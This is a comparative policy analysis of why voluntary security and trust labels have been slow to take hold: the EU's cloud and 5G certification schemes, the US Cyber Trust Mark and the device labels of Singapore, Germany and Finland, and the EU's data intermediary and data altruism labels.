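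France led the push for sovereignty requirements, which the Netherlands, Ireland and Sweden, among others, opposed. Critics of a purely technical scheme argued that it would give EU certificates to the *hyperscalers*, the very large and mostly American cloud companies, and deepen Europe's dependence on them. The European Commission reports that non-EU countries and industry outside the EU applied political pressure against the requirements. When a 2024 draft dropped the sovereignty requirements, European companies including Airbus, Deutsche Telekom and Orange objected. By then, discussion in the ECCG, a group of technical authorities, had turned political.

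Each side had a reasonable argument. Keeping data in Europe does little by itself, because the CLOUD Act applies to companies under US jurisdiction wherever they store their data. A rule on ownership and control addresses the risk more directly, but it would exclude many of the providers that European customers already use. Deciding whether to accept that tradeoff is a matter of foreign and industrial policy, and a certification agency has no authority to settle it.

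One reason governments fought for years over a voluntary certificate is that a European scheme replaces national schemes covering the same ground. France could have lost its own stricter rules and been left with a weaker European certificate. The European Commission concedes that the Act left the extent of this effect unclear, and says it was contested mainly over the cloud scheme. The other reason is that voluntary certificates can become compulsory. The Cyber Resilience Act and the NIS 2 Directive, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of essential services, both allow for compulsory certification, and public buyers can ask for certificates in tenders. A provider that failed an ownership test might then lose contracts even though the scheme was formally voluntary.

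Meanwhile, cloud providers rely on national schemes, and the two best known resemble the two sides of the argument. Germany's C5 is a catalogue of security criteria, and an auditor reports whether the provider meets them. The provider has to disclose where it processes data and which country's laws apply to it, but foreign-owned providers can qualify, and the big American ones hold C5 attestations. Since 2022, France's SecNumCloud has also required protection from non-European law, including limits on foreign shareholdings.

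A cloud provider that sells in Germany, France, Spain and the Netherlands has to meet four different sets of security requirements, which is the fragmentation that the 2019 Act was meant to end. These national schemes also show that cloud providers go through audits when customers or governments ask for them, so indifference doesn't explain the lack of EUCS certificates. There is no comparable evidence for the GDPR's certificates.

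The 5G scheme, which was to cover mobile network technology, ran into the same problem, but with China instead of the United States. In eleven member states, suppliers that the Commission regards as high-risk reportedly account for over 40 per cent of 5G radio equipment. In the evaluation, 49 per cent of stakeholders thought geopolitical factors had harmed the certification framework.

### Where the five schemes stand

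| Scheme | What it covers | Position in the Commission's January 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| EUCC | Digital products, tested against the Common Criteria | In force since February 2025; over 20 accredited bodies; "multiple" certificates |
| EUCS | Cloud services | Blocked over non-technical risks |
| EU5G | 5G mobile network technology | Blocked over non-technical risks |
| Identity wallets | Apps in which people keep official digital identity documents | In development; possible problems at the high assurance level |
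| Managed security services | Firms that run other organisations' cyber defences | In development; possible problems at the high assurance level |

The European Commission expected the cloud and 5G schemes to stay blocked unless the law changed, and in early December 2026 the replacement law was still under negotiation. The wallet scheme is the most urgent of the remaining schemes, because EU law already requires wallets to be certified.

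### The proposed replacement

The Cybersecurity Act 2 would keep the sequence of request, draft, opinion and adoption, but add deadlines. Each request would include the scheme's scope, a development plan and a timetable. ENISA and the Commission would have two to two and a half years in total, ENISA to deliver the draft and the Commission to prepare it for adoption. The planned procedure gives the ECCG 30 days for its opinion and allows 60 days when a draft goes back for changes. A regularly updated strategic plan would replace the delayed work programme. ENISA would take full charge of drafting and would maintain schemes after adoption. Minor technical updates would no longer need a committee vote.

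These changes would help with the kind of delay that held up the EUCC. They would do less for the EUCS, because a committee of member states would still vote on each scheme and a deadline cannot make a majority of them agree. To address that problem, the Commission proposes to limit certification to technical risks and deal with foreign influence in a separate part of the law that covers supply chains. The EU would assess the risks in a supply chain, list its key assets, and then restrict suppliers from countries it considers a cybersecurity concern, which could include barring them from certification. The impact assessment describes limiting the scope of certification as "inefficient" without the supply-chain framework.

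The proposal would also give firms a better reason to apply. The current framework certifies products, services and processes, but not an organisation's security as a whole. The new law would allow this, and a certificate could then show compliance with the NIS 2 Directive and other EU laws that a scheme covers. A hospital or power company that now documents similar measures for several authorities might save real work, a benefit that a GDPR certificate does not offer. The AI Act also refers to cybersecurity certificates as a way to show compliance.

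The Commission estimates that the whole package, including changes unrelated to certification, would save businesses up to €15.3 billion over five years. It would cost ENISA up to €161.3 million and national authorities up to €80 million over the same period. The savings estimate deserves some caution because the 2017 forecasts also assumed that schemes would appear on time.

### Why certification stays voluntary

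The European Commission considered a stronger version of the reform that would have let it make organisation-wide certification compulsory. After assessing the risks and the effect on the market, it could have imposed the requirement on some or all essential entities in the most critical sectors under the NIS 2 Directive. It chose the voluntary version, which it defends as proportionate. Other EU laws could still require certificates for particular uses, as they do for wallets.

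Mandatory certification would have guaranteed demand, but it would also have put great pressure on the supply of auditors. The Commission estimates that the directive covers at least 160,000 organisations. If one in ten needed a certificate, that would require at least 16,000 audits under a scheme that nobody has yet written. Given the record since 2019, postponing mandatory certification seems sensible.

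The Commission also rejected abolishing the framework. ENISA could have published technical specifications instead, but no independent body would have checked whether anyone met them. As evidence of "clear market demand" for certification, the impact assessment cites the 66.67 per cent of micro-businesses that strongly agreed that it improves security. This evidence is weak because the micro-businesses were only a fraction of 79 businesses, and a firm can believe that certification improves security without wanting to pay for it.

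### Industry's complaints and the negotiations

Many of industry's objections to the existing framework are about how the EU runs it. Companies complained that the process was not transparent enough and involved them too little, and members of the official stakeholder group felt left out. Yet ENISA often consulted the same organisations several times through different groups. Private stakeholders also asked the Commission to clarify whether schemes should cover non-technical risks.

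The other main complaint is that the framework overlaps with other laws. More than half of survey respondents saw overlaps with other EU initiatives, although 83 per cent still rated the framework as at least fairly coherent with them. Stakeholders worried in particular that the Cyber Resilience Act would duplicate requirements, and certifiers working under both laws face different rules on competence and supervision. The framework's certificates also overlap with the GDPR's, and the European Commission found no meaningful collaboration between ENISA and the European Data Protection Board on linking the two systems. Tarn could therefore end up paying for two audits of the same archive.

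The new proposal would align some of these rules, but its supply-chain part brings a much larger cost. Phasing out high-risk equipment could cost mobile network operators €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year over five years, so they have a strong reason to resist the package, which also contains the certification reforms.

That part of the law has already changed in the negotiations. Member states have reportedly given up the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (30 November 2026) and Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (3 December 2026). Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, would still face restrictions in critical infrastructure. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament must agree on the text before it becomes law.

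The concession matters for certification because the Commission was counting on the supply-chain rules to remove the political argument from the schemes. The remaining rules may be enough to unblock the 5G scheme, where the concern is Chinese equipment. They were always less likely to settle the cloud dispute, since few expected the EU to designate the United States as a cybersecurity risk. In January 2026 the Commission was preparing a separate Cloud and AI Development Act to strengthen European cloud services for highly critical uses. Until governments agree on how far to rely on American providers, they can reopen the same argument whenever a cloud scheme comes to a vote.

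## Security labels for smart devices: the United States, Singapore, Germany and Finland

A shopper cannot tell from the box whether an internet-connected camera, door lock or television is secure. Finland began awarding a security label to such products in 2019, Singapore followed in 2020, and Germany passed a law creating one in 2021. The United States announced its label in 2023, but no product carries it yet. The four schemes cover similar goods and are voluntary, except for routers in Singapore.

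The three working schemes also drew heavily on the same security standard for consumer devices, EN 303 645, which the European standards organisation ETSI published in 2020 after a first version in 2019. Among other things, makers that follow it give researchers a way to report flaws, keep the software up to date, and do not ship every unit with the same default password. Because the products and requirements are so alike, differences in uptake are more likely to come from how each government set up its scheme.

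### Who does what in the American programme

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created the US Cyber Trust Mark through a rule adopted in March 2024, not under a statute establishing the label. Congress had set security requirements for the connected devices that federal agencies use, as the law firm Wiley noted in *FCC Continues Push to Establish IoT Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2024), but it had not created a label for consumers. The FCC relied on its general powers over equipment that emits radio waves, so the programme covers only wireless products. A later commission could change or abandon the programme through a new rulemaking, without an act of Congress.

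The FCC owns the programme and keeps final control. A *lead administrator*, a private organisation, recommends the technical standards, the tests and the label's design, and plans the publicity campaign. *Label administrators*, which are private certifiers, decide which products may carry the label. Under the FCC's 2024 order, a manufacturer has an accredited laboratory test its product and then applies to a label administrator.

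The U.S. label has a single level, so a product either has the mark or doesn't. Grace Burkard of ioXt Alliance, the lead administrator, told Collins (2026), in *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark*, that laboratories will test the mobile app and cloud service along with the device. This makes each test larger, but it is sensible because a camera with secure hardware can still leak video through a badly protected server. A QR code on the box will link to details such as how long the maker promises security updates.

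The private bodies carry the financial risk. When the FCC chose the ioXt Alliance, it stated that it did not intend to commit any federal money and that the label administrators would share the lead administrator's costs (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026). They will presumably recover those costs from manufacturers. The ioXt Alliance has separately introduced membership dues, which start at $2,500 a year and rise with a company's revenue, and it lists certification under the mark among the benefits. Manufacturers cannot tell from the dues what a label will cost, because laboratories can hardly price tests that the FCC has not yet adopted.

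An industry group, the Cybersecurity Coalition, warned the FCC at the proposal stage that the programme's design was too complex, too costly and untested, and that this could limit adoption. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FCC Proposes Overly Complex IoT Cybersecurity Labeling Program* summarises the group's comments. Nobody can yet judge whether it was right about adoption, because the programme has not opened to manufacturers.

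### Two years with administrators and no label

In December 2024 the FCC chose UL Solutions, a large American testing company, as lead administrator and conditionally approved 11 label administrators. In June 2025 UL delivered its recommendations on the technical requirements and the label's design, according to Covington's *FCC Opens Application Window for New Cyber Trust Mark Program Lead Administrator* (2026).

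The FCC paused the programme in the same month. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators* reported that the reason was UL's joint venture with a Chinese firm. The concern is real, since a body that helps to run a security programme may learn about weaknesses in products before the public does. But the joint venture was about two decades old, so the FCC could have checked for it before selecting UL, which would have taken much less time than an inquiry afterwards.

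CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, gave up its role as a label administrator in August 2025, saying that it still supported the programme but that enough other organisations were taking part. According to *Consumer tech group anticipates next steps in IoT cyber labeling program* (Friedman, 2025), the national security review was winding down by November, and the Consumer Technology Association expected the FCC to ask for comments on technical requirements "relatively soon". UL withdrew as lead administrator on 19 December 2025. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces 20-Business Day Filing Window* (2026) records both withdrawals.

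The FCC took applications for a new lead in January 2026 and selected ioXt, an American non-profit that works on device security, on 13 April. At that point, FCC staff were still reviewing UL's recommendations, ten months after receiving them. In August the FCC conditionally approved two more label administrators and kept applications open for others.

None of the conditionally approved certifiers could yet approve a label. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026) requires each one to sign a trademark agreement, write a plan for managing its own cybersecurity risks, and obtain accreditation for this programme under ISO/IEC 17065, the general standard for certifiers. The FCC has not yet finalised the programme's standards. Once they and the test procedures take effect, a certifier has six months to obtain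 accreditation, but it can apply only after the FCC has arranged the accreditation with the accrediting bodies.

The Cyber Trust Mark is unusual among dormant schemes, where the usual worry is that certifiers will not come forward. It has more than ten willing certifiers but no rules for them to apply, so no product can lawfully carry the mark as of early December 2026, 33 months after the FCC adopted the rule.

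### What the FCC has still to settle

On 27 October 2026 the FCC published a notice asking for comments on how to run the programme, and announced that Commissioner Olivia Trusty would lead it. Trusty aims to have labelled products on sale in 2027. The notice appeared in the Federal Register on 23 November, and comments are due by 23 December.

According to Geller (2026), in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*, the FCC's questions cover the label's design and placement, the display of product information, renewal, checks on products already on sale, complaints, and what happens when an administrator leaves. The last question clearly stems from UL's departure as administrator.

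A committee of stakeholders recommended that manufacturers renew the US Cyber Trust Mark every five years, arguing that a shorter period would burden them. The FCC's staff prefer three years because threats to connected devices change quickly (*FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products*, 2026). The FCC is also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors, home security cameras and products marketed to children. A three-year renewal period would not be unusually strict, since Singapore's label lasts three years at most and Germany's normally two.

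The security controls that a product must have, the methods for testing them, and the public register of labelled products are all still undecided, according to Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026). If certifiers use their full six months for accreditation, the FCC would have to adopt standards by about the spring of 2027 for labelled products to reach shops late that year. That is possible because UL has already written a draft, but it leaves little time for another dispute.

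Wiley also raised the risk of lawsuits for firms that apply. The FCC declined to create a safe harbour or override state law, so a company could still be sued if its labelled product is hacked, and the plaintiff could quote the label as a public statement about security. Trusty and other supporters expect the mark to win customers, but a cautious legal department may want evidence of that before the company applies.

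### The federal purchasing requirement

In January 2025, President Biden ordered federal agencies to buy consumer smart devices only if they carried the US Cyber Trust Mark. President Trump rewrote that part of the order in June 2025 but kept the requirement. The White House's *Executive Order 14306* (2025) requires the officials responsible for federal procurement rules to take steps towards making vendors label these products by 4 January 2027.

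The direction therefore formally remains in force, but it needs an amendment to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing, and there is little sign of one. The deadline for starting the amendment was January 2026. In mid-2025 it was not on the government's list of open rulemaking cases, according to Mondaq's *Trump's New Cybersecurity Executive Order*. In June 2026 officials proposed a consolidated set of security rules for suppliers. Wiley's detailed summary, *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026), covers restrictions on Chinese telecoms equipment, drones and ByteDance apps, but does not mention the mark. This is weak evidence that no amendment is coming, because the requirement could be in a separate rule.

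The requirement will almost certainly not be enforced on 4 January 2027, because no consumer smart device has the label and agencies would be unable to buy any. Public purchasing can create demand for a certificate only once somebody can issue it.

### Singapore

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched the Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in October 2020. No special statute created the voluntary part of the scheme. The agency itself publishes the requirements, receives applications and issues labels, and it uses private laboratories only for the higher levels.

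| Level | What the product must show | Who provides the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic security, such as no universal default password and a supply of software updates | The maker's declaration |
| 2 | In addition, development according to secure design principles | The maker's declaration |
| 3 | In addition, an analysis of the software for known weaknesses | An approved laboratory |
| 4 | In addition, resistance to a structured attempt to break in | An approved laboratory |

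So a small manufacturer can start with a declaration and supporting documents, and pay for laboratory testing later if customers respond to the label. The agency also waived its application fees for the first year. The scheme had attracted about 200 products by its second anniversary, and the number later rose to several hundred.

Routers account for part of that number. An attacker who controls a router can watch or redirect the home's internet traffic, and can use thousands of routers together to attack other targets. Since April 2021, Wi-Fi routers for home use have had to meet security requirements equivalent to Level 1 before firms can sell them in Singapore. The telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, enforces this through the approval it already required before such equipment could be sold, while the rest of the scheme remained voluntary.

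The total count therefore overstates voluntary demand, and it includes products that have not been independently tested alongside those that have. Counting non-router products separately for each level would give a much better picture, and the agency's public list of labelled products makes this feasible.

The router rule may also have encouraged voluntary labelling. A company that has already prepared the paperwork for its routers knows the agency and the requirements, so labelling its cameras costs less. The product list could also show how many firms labelled other products after their routers.

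### Germany and Finland

Germany gave its label the firmest legal basis of the four. The IT Security Act 2.0 of May 2021 added the *IT-Sicherheitskennzeichen* (IT security label) to the law governing the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The BSI opened applications in December 2021, starting with routers and email services, and later added smart televisions, cameras, speakers, toys and other devices.

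The German label has a single level and, in CE marking terms, is closer to self-declaration than to certification. The maker declares that the product meets the standard the BSI recognises for its category, and the BSI checks whether the documents are plausible. The BSI does not test the product before issuing the label, but it can inspect the product later and withdraw the label if it finds a fault. The label's QR code leads to a BSI page about the product, where the office can post current security information.

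The email provider mail.de received Germany's first label in February 2022, nine months after the Act. Applicants don't need a laboratory, so their main costs are the BSI's fee and their own staff time. Even so, only dozens of products had the label during the first few years, in a country of more than 80 million people with a large electronics market.

Finland was the first of the four countries to introduce a label. Its transport and communications agency, Traficom, launched the Cybersecurity Label in November 2019 without a dedicated statute. Traficom owns the label as a trademark and sets the terms of use. The label first went to a smart-home hub, a heating control service and a fitness watch, all from companies active in Finland.

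Finland's label has one level and requires an outside assessment of every product. The manufacturer pays the assessor, and also pays Traficom an annual fee of a few hundred euros, which is small compared with the cost of testing. The scheme had labelled only around 20 products after several years.

### Recognition between countries

A manufacturer that sells in many countries does not want to repeat the labeling process in each one. Singapore signed agreements with Finland in October 2021 and Germany in October 2022 so that a label from either Singapore or the partner country can count in the other.

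The terms of mutual recognition depend on how much testing each label requires. Singapore treats the Finnish label as equal to its own Level 3, the first level that requires laboratory testing, and the German label as equal to Level 2, which relies on a manufacturer's declaration. In return, Finland accepts products with Singapore's label at Level 3 or higher, and Germany accepts them at Level 2 or higher. South Korea joined Singapore's network through an agreement in 2024.

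These agreements to recognise each other's labels were easier to reach than a common European scheme, because neither government had to give up its own label. They also required much less trust than the EU's cloud scheme, which would have replaced national rules. But a camera maker that sees no benefit in a German label gains little when Germany recognises its Singaporean one. The United States cannot take part until it has a working label, although ioXt and the FCC both refer to similar programmes abroad.

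### What the comparison supports

| | United States | Singapore | Germany | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | FCC rule, 2024 | Agency scheme; telecoms rules for routers | Statute, 2021 | Agency scheme and trademark |
| First label | None by December 2026 | 2020 | 2022 | 2019 |
| Levels | One | Four | One | One |
| Evidence | Laboratory test | Declaration (1–2), laboratory (3–4) | Declaration, checked on paper | Outside assessment |
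| Products labelled | None | Several hundred | Dozens in the first years | About 20 |

The counts for the three working schemes are approximate and date from the early to mid-2020s, so only the large differences between them are informative.

The clearest result is that labels came sooner where one public agency ran the scheme. Singapore, Germany and Finland have all issued labels, and in each country a single agency adopted requirements based on an existing standard and awarded the label itself. Germany needed nine months from statute to first label. In the United States, the work passes from a private lead administrator to the FCC, then to accrediting bodies, certifiers and laboratories, and each has to wait for the one before. When the FCC began to doubt the lead administrator, all the later steps stopped.

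The inquiry into UL explains part of the delay. Without it, the FCC might have proposed standards in 2025. But the inquiry had ended by December 2025, and a year later the FCC has still not adopted the technical requirements. The American procedure also includes public comment periods, which the other agencies could keep shorter. Still, three other governments have written security tests for consumer devices, so writing one is not in itself hard.

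Legal form explains very little. Germany has a statute and modest uptake, while Singapore's voluntary levels have no special statute and the highest count.

Market size and start date do not explain the ranking either. Singapore and Finland each have roughly six million inhabitants, and Germany has about fourteen times as many, yet Germany comes second. Finland began eleven months before Singapore but has far fewer labelled products. Market size could still matter for the United States, because a label that opens the world's largest consumer market might attract manufacturers who would ignore one for Finland.

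Letting firms declare that their products comply may be necessary for a label to cover many products in a small market, but it is evidently not enough. Finland requires an outside assessment for every product, while Singapore lets a firm start with a declaration. A maker of cheap smart plugs might accept some paperwork but refuse to pay for laboratory tests. However, Germany requires no laboratory test either, and its label attracted only dozens of products in its first years.

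Unlike Germany's scheme, Singapore's has a compulsory element and several levels on which firms can compete. Singapore also imports nearly all its devices, often through a few large distributors and retailers, who may find it easy to ask every supplier for the label. Germany belongs to the EU's single market, where a manufacturer designs one box for many countries and may not want a German label on packages sold in Spain. Any of these differences could explain the gap in uptake, but four countries are too few to separate their effects.

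The number of labels also does not show whether buyers use them. Burkard told Collins that Americans are willing to pay more for products with stronger protection. Survey respondents tend to say the same, but their answers often differ from what people choose in shops. Many labels based on declarations may also mean less for security than a few based on tests. Finland's 20 products went through an outside assessment, while some of Singapore's several hundred did not.

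### The Cyber Resilience Act makes the requirements compulsory

The EU is now taking a different approach with the Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation that entered into force in December 2024 and sets security requirements for nearly all products with digital elements, both hardware and software. Its main duties, which apply from 11 December 2027, require manufacturers to design products to be secure, ship them with safe default settings, deal with vulnerabilities, and provide security updates throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Since September 2026 manufacturers have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

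Part of this obligation has applied since August 2025, when EU rules on radio equipment began requiring internet-connected wireless devices to protect networks and, in many cases, personal data. A fall in applications for the German or Finnish label after that date would therefore not prove that firms had lost interest in security.

Most makers will assess their own products under the Act and then affix the CE marking. Stricter rules apply to a list of "important" products, which includes routers, smart door locks, security cameras and baby monitors. Makers of these products can rely on their own assessment only if they fully apply a harmonised standard or common specifications, or hold a suitable European certificate. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the product. If the standards arrive late, as they often do, makers of baby monitors will all need the same few notified bodies at the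 same time, and they won't be able to sell their products without a certificate.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act removes much of the original purpose of the national labels. The German label shows that the maker has declared basic security. From December 2027, the CE marking will imply a similar declaration for every connected device on sale in the EU, backed by heavier penalties. Under EU law, only the CE marking may attest conformity with the product laws that require it, so Germany and Finland cannot use their labels as a second mark of compliance with the Act.

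The labels could survive by offering more than the CE marking does. Finland's could show that an outsider has tested the product, which the CE marking usually will not. Germany's could remain useful as a link to current security information, because a printed CE marking cannot be updated when a new flaw is discovered. In both cases manufacturers would pay extra to show that they exceed the legal minimum. The low uptake so far suggests that few will want to, although some may once all their competitors meet the minimum.

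Outside the EU, the Act could have the opposite effect. A company that sells the same camera in Berlin, Singapore and Chicago will have to meet the European requirements anyway, so adding a voluntary label elsewhere will cost less, provided the other schemes accept the same evidence. For the Cyber Trust Mark, this depends on test methods that the FCC has not yet chosen. If Trusty's timetable holds, the first American labels will reach shops at about the time the European rules take effect, and manufacturers will already have paid for much of the security work that the American label is supposed to encourage.

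## The EU's labels for trusted data sharing

Certifiers for the American device label still need accreditation before they can approve a product. The EU left that step out of the two labels in its Data Governance Act, a 2022 regulation that aims to get people and companies to share more data. One label is for *data intermediaries*, neutral businesses that connect those who hold data with those who want to use it. The other is for *data altruism* organisations, which collect data that people or companies share without seeking a reward, for the common good, such as medical research. The Act has applied since 24 September 2023, according to EU Reporter's *European strategy for data* (2023).

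### What each label requires

An intermediary may charge for its service but may not sell the data it handles or develop its own products from them. According to the European Commission's register page, the other main conditions are that the intermediary keeps the service legally separate from its other business, sets prices that don't depend on whether a customer also buys something else from it, and uses the data it acquires only to improve the intermediation service.

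If Tarn, the archive company, opened a marketplace where local businesses sell traffic data to app developers, it would have to set up a second company to run the marketplace. It also could not offer a discount to customers who store their archives with Tarn.

Every intermediary must notify a national authority before it starts. It can then operate immediately in all member states, according to the text of the Act in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*. The label is optional. An intermediary that wants it asks the authority to confirm that it meets the requirements. If the authority does so, the intermediary may call itself a recognised provider and use a common EU logo, as the Spanish government's *Data intermediation services providers* explains.

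Data altruism organisations don't have to register. Those that want the label must pursue objectives of general interest, work on a not-for-profit basis and be legally independent of any profit-making entity, according to *Registration of a data altruism organisation in the Austrian register*, a page on USP, Austria's official business portal. They must also keep their altruism work functionally separate from their other activities. Once an organisation is on its national register, it may use the label.

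A registered organisation must also comply with a rulebook within 18 months of it taking effect. The Commission was supposed to write the rulebook, but it was still "forthcoming" in November 2025. Organisations that registered before then agreed to follow rules that had not yet been published.

### Why public authorities award the labels

In its 2020 impact assessment for the Act, the European Commission considered using private certifiers. It noted that setting up accreditation in a new field would take time, and that an existing public authority might get the scheme running sooner. It rejected industry self-regulation because the market had no natural forum for it and the Commission doubted that companies could agree on strict neutrality criteria. It thought a single European body would be too expensive and politically difficult.

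The design thus avoids two of the delays that held up GDPR certification. The Act itself sets the conditions, so no scheme owner has to draft criteria and get them approved. It also doesn't need certifiers to find the work profitable, though it still depends on each member state naming an authority to do that work.

### Who has registered

The EU register of intermediaries opened on 24 January 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert, four months after the Act began to apply. By July 2025 it had 24 entries, eight of them Dutch, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DGA in practice* (2025). The total rose to 27 in November 2025 and 33 in May 2026.

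| Country | Registered intermediaries, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| France | 12 |
| Netherlands | 10 |
| Belgium | 3 |
| Finland | 2 |
| Spain | 2 |
| Sweden | 2 |
| Austria | 1 |
| Hungary | 1 |
| Other 19 member states | 0 |

Two countries account for two-thirds of the entries, and Germany and Italy have none. The register gained nine entries in the ten months to May 2026. At that pace it would reach 100 in about 2032.

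These figures are for notifications, which are compulsory. The register does not show which of the 33 have asked an authority to confirm their compliance, so the number entitled to use the label may well be lower.

Data altruism organisations are harder to count. The Act requires national registers and an EU-wide one, but the Commission gave no total when it reviewed the Act's problems in November 2025. It did mention a need to increase uptake, which suggests that few organisations have registered.

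### What the Commission expected

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) compares the 27 registrations with an expected market of 100 to 150 providers. In the 2020 impact assessment, however, 100 to 150 was an estimate of the intermediaries already active in Europe. Since the Act obliges intermediaries to notify, a market of that size should have produced at least 100 notifications even without growth.

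The estimate is rough, however, and predates the final legal definition of an intermediary. Its examples include Siemens's industrial data platform MindSphere, the marketplace Dawex and the personal-data operator Peercraft, but none of these names appears on the 2026 register. Some of the businesses counted in 2020 may fall outside the definition, and others may have closed or failed to notify. There is a shortfall, but nobody knows how many firms should be on the register.

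The forecasts for individual firms were far more optimistic. In a model built for the European Commission, the consultancy Deloitte forecast that a certified intermediary would double its revenue in the first year, then increase it by 50 per cent in the second and 25 per cent in the third, nearly quadrupling it overall. In the same model, a voluntary label cost €20,000 to €50,000 to obtain and €20,000 to €35,000 a year to renew.

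Registration turned out to be much cheaper than expected, at least in Austria, where it is free according to USP's *Registration of data intermediation services*. Even so, Austria has only one registered intermediary. Many more firms would have registered if they had believed even a fraction of the revenue forecast.

The European Commission expected its voluntary scheme for data altruism to have about 1,250 organisations and some 5 million citizens taking part by 2028. It relied partly on a 2020 consultation in which 87 per cent of respondents said there were too few mechanisms for altruistic sharing, and concluded that people were willing to share data but lacked the tools. But such answers are weak evidence that anyone will set up an organisation to provide the tools.

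### More duties than benefits

Intermediaries complain most often about having to set up a separate company. At a meeting of the European Data Innovation Board, the expert group that advises on the Act, half of the respondents called this requirement especially burdensome. The European Commission estimates the overhead at about €40,000 a year for a firm with 50 employees, roughly Tarn's size, or about a sixth of an intermediary's fixed costs. One mid-sized company said that splitting off its intermediation business would cost more than €1 million.

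The restrictions on using data may matter more. Intermediaries told the researchers evaluating the Act that the bans on enriching data and analysing it across sectors limit what they can sell. Stakeholders almost consistently complained that they could not find a sound financial model without these extra services. The researchers also found that the market was immature and that few potential customers had heard of data intermediation services.

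Neutrality therefore limits what intermediaries can earn, because the Act forbids the services that customers might pay for. The firms accept that users need to trust an intermediary, but they doubt that trust alone will bring in enough revenue.

The label offers little to offset these costs. Notification alone gives an intermediary the right to operate across the EU, so requesting the label adds only a title and a logo. The logo carries a QR code that links to the register, according to Agence Europe's *Data governance act, European Commission is introducing common logos*, but the register also lists every notified competitor. The Act provides no tax relief or safe harbour with either label.

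Data altruism organisations have even less reason to register. Under the GDPR, a university hospital can already ask patients for consent to use their data in research. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, told the Commission in 2020 that the GDPR's rules on consent already made data altruism possible. Registration adds conditions and reporting to something the hospital is already allowed to do. Respondents to a later consultation named administrative or legal complexity as the biggest obstacle to altruistic sharing, ahead of low trust and financial sustainability.

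### Late authorities and unclear scope

The other explanations involve governments and the drafting of the law. In May 2024 the European Commission opened infringement proceedings against 18 of the 27 member states because they had not notified it of a competent authority. Six still had not done so in November 2025, according to the Commission. An intermediary based in one of those countries may have had nobody to notify.

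The Netherlands was late to put an authority in charge of the Act, which held back registration, but it recovered quickly. The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) took on the role only in November 2024, fourteen months after the Act began to apply, according to ACM's *Data Governance Act*. When ACM approved the first Dutch intermediary, it publicly called on others to register. By July 2025, the country had eight registered intermediaries.

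Elsewhere, at least 13 countries had an authority but no registered intermediary. By November 2025, 21 member states had notified an authority, but six months later only eight had an intermediary on the register. Some of the authorities without entries may be new, and others may have done little to find the firms they supervise. If every country matched the Dutch rate per head, the EU would have about 250 intermediaries, and at the French rate about 80. More active authorities could plausibly raise the total a good deal, unless the Netherlands has more of these businesses to begin with.

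Firms can also argue that the Act does not apply to them. The definition of an intermediary depends on a commercial element that stakeholders found unclear, and it exempts services for "closed groups". The French authority warned that companies appeared to be using this exemption to avoid the obligations. cep's *Data Governance Act*, a think tank brief on the original proposal, had already warned that vague provisions on these services would create legal uncertainty and allow regulatory arbitrage.

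An empty register suggests weak demand for the label, since no accreditation procedure held intermediaries back and delays in appointing authorities no longer explain the absence of entries in most member states. But because notification is compulsory, the register mainly shows how many firms run this kind of business and accept that the Act covers them. A company that avoids the business because it cannot add analytics, or that relies on the closed-group exemption, has not rejected the label itself. The voluntary data altruism register is a more direct test of demand, although the missing rulebook gives cautious organisations a good reason to wait.

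### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, after a four-week call for evidence, the European Commission proposed to repeal the Data Governance Act and move both labels into the Data Act. This was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) presents moving the labels as a way to make both forms of data sharing more attractive.

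Notification would become voluntary for intermediaries, like the label. According to *EU Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, they would no longer need a separate company but would still have to keep their operations functionally separate. Data altruism organisations would keep their label, but the rulebook would disappear, along with the member states' duty to establish national arrangements for data altruism, which the Commission had found ineffective.

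The table sets the proposal beside the option the European Commission preferred in 2020 and the law that the EU adopted.

| | Preferred option, 2020 | Data Governance Act, 2022 | Digital Omnibus proposal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediaries | Voluntary label | Compulsory notification, voluntary label | Voluntary notification and label |
| Data altruism organisations | Compulsory authorisation | Voluntary registration and label | Voluntary registration and label, no rulebook |

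For intermediaries, the proposal largely returns to the 2020 plan. The impact assessment had warned that the market was too young for compulsory certification, which would probably keep many new businesses out. The Act's notification duty is lighter than certification, but the Act also imposed its neutrality conditions on every intermediary, so the warning was at least partly right.

The European Commission estimates that dropping the separate-company requirement would save up to €6 million a year, and that lower costs would attract 21 to 36 new providers. Both figures assume 150 existing providers, but only 27 had registered. With 27, the saving would be about €1.1 million a year, and the same percentage growth would add only four to six firms. Removing the requirement may still be sensible, but it will not by itself create the market the Commission expected in 2020.

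The Commission accepts that the change could reduce oversight, transparency and user trust, but considers the effect limited while the market is small. It calls the amendments technical, while MediaLaws' *The Data Omnibus* describes them as substantive. EDRi's *Improvements needed on the Data Acquis-related parts of the Digital Omnibus* (2026) says they have received far less scrutiny than the changes to the GDPR and the AI Act. The disagreement is partly about what the label is for. A voluntary neutrality rule protects only people who look for the logo, rather than everyone who uses an intermediary.

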